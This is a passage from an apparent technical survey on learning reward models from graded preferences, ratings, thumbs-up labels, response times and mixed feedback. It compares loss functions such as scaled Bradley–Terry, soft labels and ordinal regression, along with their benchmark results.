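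In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues compared this loss with scaled Bradley–Terry, which multiplies the ordinary loss by the grade. A pair graded 3 ("much better") then counts as much as three pairs graded 1 ("slightly better"). Raters first scored each answer from 0 to 4 and then graded their preference between the two. They couldn't choose a tie, because the researchers wanted them to look for small differences, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

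The grade and the difference in helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90. This is much better agreement than Bansal and colleagues found, probably because the same people gave both judgements in one sitting. The preferences still added information, since raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model picks the better of two answers. The models trained with the ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7, and one trained only on helpfulness scores reached 93.0. The researchers conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little if the training loss uses all the information in the labels.

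Preference strengths made even less difference when the researchers trained a policy directly on the preferences. Policies trained with DPO versions of the three losses scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, with margins of error of nearly three points. The original model scored 55.7. A policy trained by reinforcement learning with their best reward model scored 85.0, so the training method mattered far more than how DPO used the preference strengths.

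### Treating strength as a share of people

Liu and colleagues propose telling raters what the words mean. Under their guideline, "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. The training loss then uses this share, $z$, as a soft label:

$$-z\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Training with a label of 0.75 for "slightly better" moves the reward gap between the two answers towards 1.1, the gap at which the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 75% win rate for the preferred answer. A tie gets a label of 0.5.

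Liu and colleagues assume that labels are right on average. If 80% of people prefer an answer, for example, raters who can only choose a winner should pick it 80% of the time. If a win counts as 1 and a tie as 0.5, raters with a tie option could instead pick it 60% of the time and call a tie 40% of the time, which also averages 0.8. The variance of a label then falls from 0.16 to 0.06. If "slightly better" stood for exactly 0.8, every rater could give that label and the variance would be zero. Liu and colleagues prove that finer grades of this kind make a reward model less prone to fitting noise than labels that record only the winner.

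In their experiments, a large reward model simulated the raters. They trained two small models, with 1 and 2 billion parameters, and tested them on RewardBench:

| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Winner or tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding ties. However, the researchers generated the labels to satisfy the assumption exactly. Real raters may be bad at estimating what share of people would agree with them.

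In a second experiment, replacing a quarter of the clear-cut pairs with ties hardly changed the smaller model's accuracy on RewardBench and raised the larger model's from 83.2% to 84.9%. The change affected the predicted probabilities much more. The larger model's average loss against the exact shares fell from 6.48 to 0.60, probably because ties stopped the reward gaps from growing so large.

This approach doesn't resolve Whitfill and Slocum's objection. If everyone would prefer the answer without the spelling mistake, that answer gets a label of 1, the same label as correct medical advice.

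### Learning where "much better" begins

The margins, multipliers and shares in these methods are numbers that the developer has to choose. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, learn them from the labels with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. They assume that a rater perceives the reward gap with some error and then picks a grade according to a set of thresholds. "Slightly better" begins at $\zeta_1$, "better" at $\zeta_2$ and "much better" at $\zeta_3$, with the same thresholds in reverse when the other answer wins. For example,

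$$P(\text{"better"}) = \sigma(\zeta_3-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_2-\Delta)$$

Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and answer A's reward is 1 higher than B's. The model predicts that raters will call A "much better" 12% of the time, "better" 26% and "slightly better" 24%, call a tie 20% of the time, and favor B the remaining 18%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the grade the rater gave. Training adjusts the thresholds and rewards together, and penalizes large thresholds because both could otherwise grow without limit.

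The losses differ most in how they treat a slight preference. The table shows how hard one label pushes the rewards apart, with negative numbers for pushing them together. It uses margins and multipliers of 1 and 3, shares of 0.75 and 1, and the thresholds above:

| Loss | "Slightly better", gap 1 | "Much better", gap 1 | "Slightly better", gap 4 | "Much better", gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
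| Margin | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Scaled | 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Soft label | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.23 | 0.02 |
| Ordinal regression | 0.00 | 0.88 | −0.89 | 0.27 |

If every rater prefers the correction of a spelling mistake, the first three losses keep widening the gap, even if all the raters call the improvement slight. Soft labels and ordinal regression stop this growth. With these thresholds, ordinal regression produces a gap of 1 when everyone calls an answer slightly better, and a gap well above 3 when everyone calls it much better. This is an advantage over win rates, provided that raters grade by importance.

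The impossibility theorem still partly applies to grades. Two developers could give the same grades to every pair and still disagree about whether four slight improvements outweigh one big one. The learned thresholds imply an answer, but that answer depends on the assumed distribution of raters' errors.

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. These are the averages over the six combinations, as percentages of pairs in which the reward model picked the better answer:

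| Loss | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4 | 62.8 |
| Scaled | 76.8 | 62.0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 59.9 |
| Ordinal regression | 78.5 | 63.8 |

Ordinal regression performed best on average, but it beat all three alternatives in just seven of the 12 tests. Its average lead over the best alternative in each test was only about 0.2 points.

These benchmarks check only which answer gets the higher reward, so they don't test the main purpose of recording strength. In a more direct test on 448 new pairs, the ordinal model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Reward models trained with the other losses, with thresholds fitted afterwards, reached at most 16.1% and 48.7%. Human grades therefore contain information about strength that a model can learn from the text of the answers.

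Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the ordinal model's errors were 87% smaller than those of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, measured by how far the wrong answer's reward exceeded the right one's. This comparison is hard to interpret because each model has its own reward scale. Dividing all of a model's rewards by ten would make its errors 90% smaller without changing any of its choices.

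### The return of plain ratings

Some robotics researchers have gone back to rating one behaviour at a time. This lets a rater mark two clips as both bad, which a comparison doesn't. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, use ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" but rely only on their order. An earlier method by White and colleagues pulled the predicted return of every clip with the same rating towards one value, even if some were better than others.

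Kharyal and colleagues instead draw one clip from each rating class, rank the clips by their predicted returns, and compare these ranks with the ratings. Suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference:

$$\frac{(0-1)^2+(2-2)^2+(1-0)^2}{3} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they have no useful gradient. The method therefore uses "soft" ranks that change smoothly with the predicted returns.

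If a rater sorts 100 clips evenly into five rating classes, the ratings imply the order of 4,000 pairs, while 100 direct comparisons give the order of only 100. But the implied orderings are right only if the rater's standard stays the same throughout.

In experiments on six simulated robot tasks, Kharyal and colleagues compared their method, R4, with White and colleagues' method and three methods that learn from comparisons. R4 learned significantly faster than all four methods in three of the tasks and ended with higher returns in four of the tasks. It received as many ratings as the comparison-based methods received comparisons, so a person would have had to watch half as many clips. However, the simulated labels contained no errors, so the experiments didn't test how R4 handles rating errors, which are the usual reason for avoiding ratings.

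They also ran a study with eight people, who each rated 100 clips for one or both of two robot tasks. The number of classes they chose to use ranged from four to 12. R4 again did better than White and colleagues' method, and nearly as well as with simulated ratings. Participants found the work easy, rating the workload 2.05 on average on a scale from 1 to 7. But the researchers trained a separate reward model for each person, which avoids the problem of pooling strict and lenient raters, and nobody in the study made comparisons. The results show that one person's ratings can be good enough to train a simulated robot.

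### Thumbs up or down

A thumbs-up is the simplest rating, and chatbot users give them without seeing a second answer. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in 2024, trains a language model on such labels without matching answers into pairs. For an answer with a thumbs-up, its loss is, apart from a weight,

$$1-\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y|x)}-z_0\right]\right)$$

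Here $z_0$ is an estimate of how far, on average, the policy has drifted from the starting model. Training makes the answer more likely relative to this reference point. For a thumbs-down, the sign inside the brackets flips, and training makes the answer less likely. The developer can give the two kinds of label different weights, which is useful when one is much rarer than the other.

The curve is flat at both ends, so KTO does little to correct the model on an answer that is already far on the wrong side of the reference point. This limits the damage from a careless thumbs-down, but a correct label that is hard to learn may also have little effect. KTO still doesn't capture how strong a preference is, because a user who mildly dislikes an answer and one whom it could have harmed both give a thumbs-down.

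### Measuring how long a choice takes

Even when raters aren't asked how strongly they prefer an answer, their response times give some indication, because people tend to decide faster when they have a clear preference. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of users who quickly skip a product they strongly dislike.

Psychologists describe this with the drift-diffusion model. A rater gathers evidence over time, and the running total drifts towards the better answer while also moving at random. The rater chooses when the total reaches one of two boundaries. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the drift equals the reward gap $\Delta$ and the boundaries are at ±1/2. The better answer then wins with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$, as in the Bradley–Terry model, and the average decision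 time is

$$\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}$$

| Reward gap | Better answer wins | Decision time compared with equal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 20% |

When the gap $\Delta$ grows from 5 to 10, the win rate hardly changes, but the decision time halves. Decision times are therefore most informative for large gaps, where comparisons are least informative. The difference between the two answers' win rates is $\tanh(\Delta/2)$, and dividing it by the average decision time gives exactly $2\Delta$, which keeps growing with the gap even where the logistic curve is flat.

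Decision times depend on more than how strongly a rater prefers an answer. A rater may stop to answer the phone, and with long answers most of the time goes into reading. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) proposes a loss in which small mistakes in the model of response times don't bias the rewards, but this doesn't help if the times reflect something other than strength of preference. People can spot a spelling mistake in a second, while a wrong drug dose may take minutes to check, so response times could make the spelling mistake look more important.

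### Mixing kinds of feedback

No single format records everything a developer might want to know, so combining several seems natural. In simulations, Metz and colleagues compared six kinds of feedback on ten control tasks: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations of good behaviour, corrections of a given clip, values for groups of similar situations and actions, and comparisons between such groups.

Other formats matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the tasks. The two kinds of group feedback generally did best, and in one task they were also more robust to errors the researchers added. But each group's label was the average true reward in that group, which people would find hard to supply.

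Metz and colleagues then trained a policy on the average prediction of all six reward models, either weighting them equally or giving more weight to more certain predictions. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, this matched the best single format. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, it did no better than the average format. Their early results suggest that a few well-chosen formats work better together than all six.

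HelpSteer2-Preference tests this with human labels. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness scores and then on graded preferences with the scaled loss. It scored 93.7 on RewardBench, compared with 93.0 for a model trained on the scores alone and 92.7 for one trained on the preferences alone. The gain is small, but collecting both kinds of judgement didn't require raters to read the answers twice.
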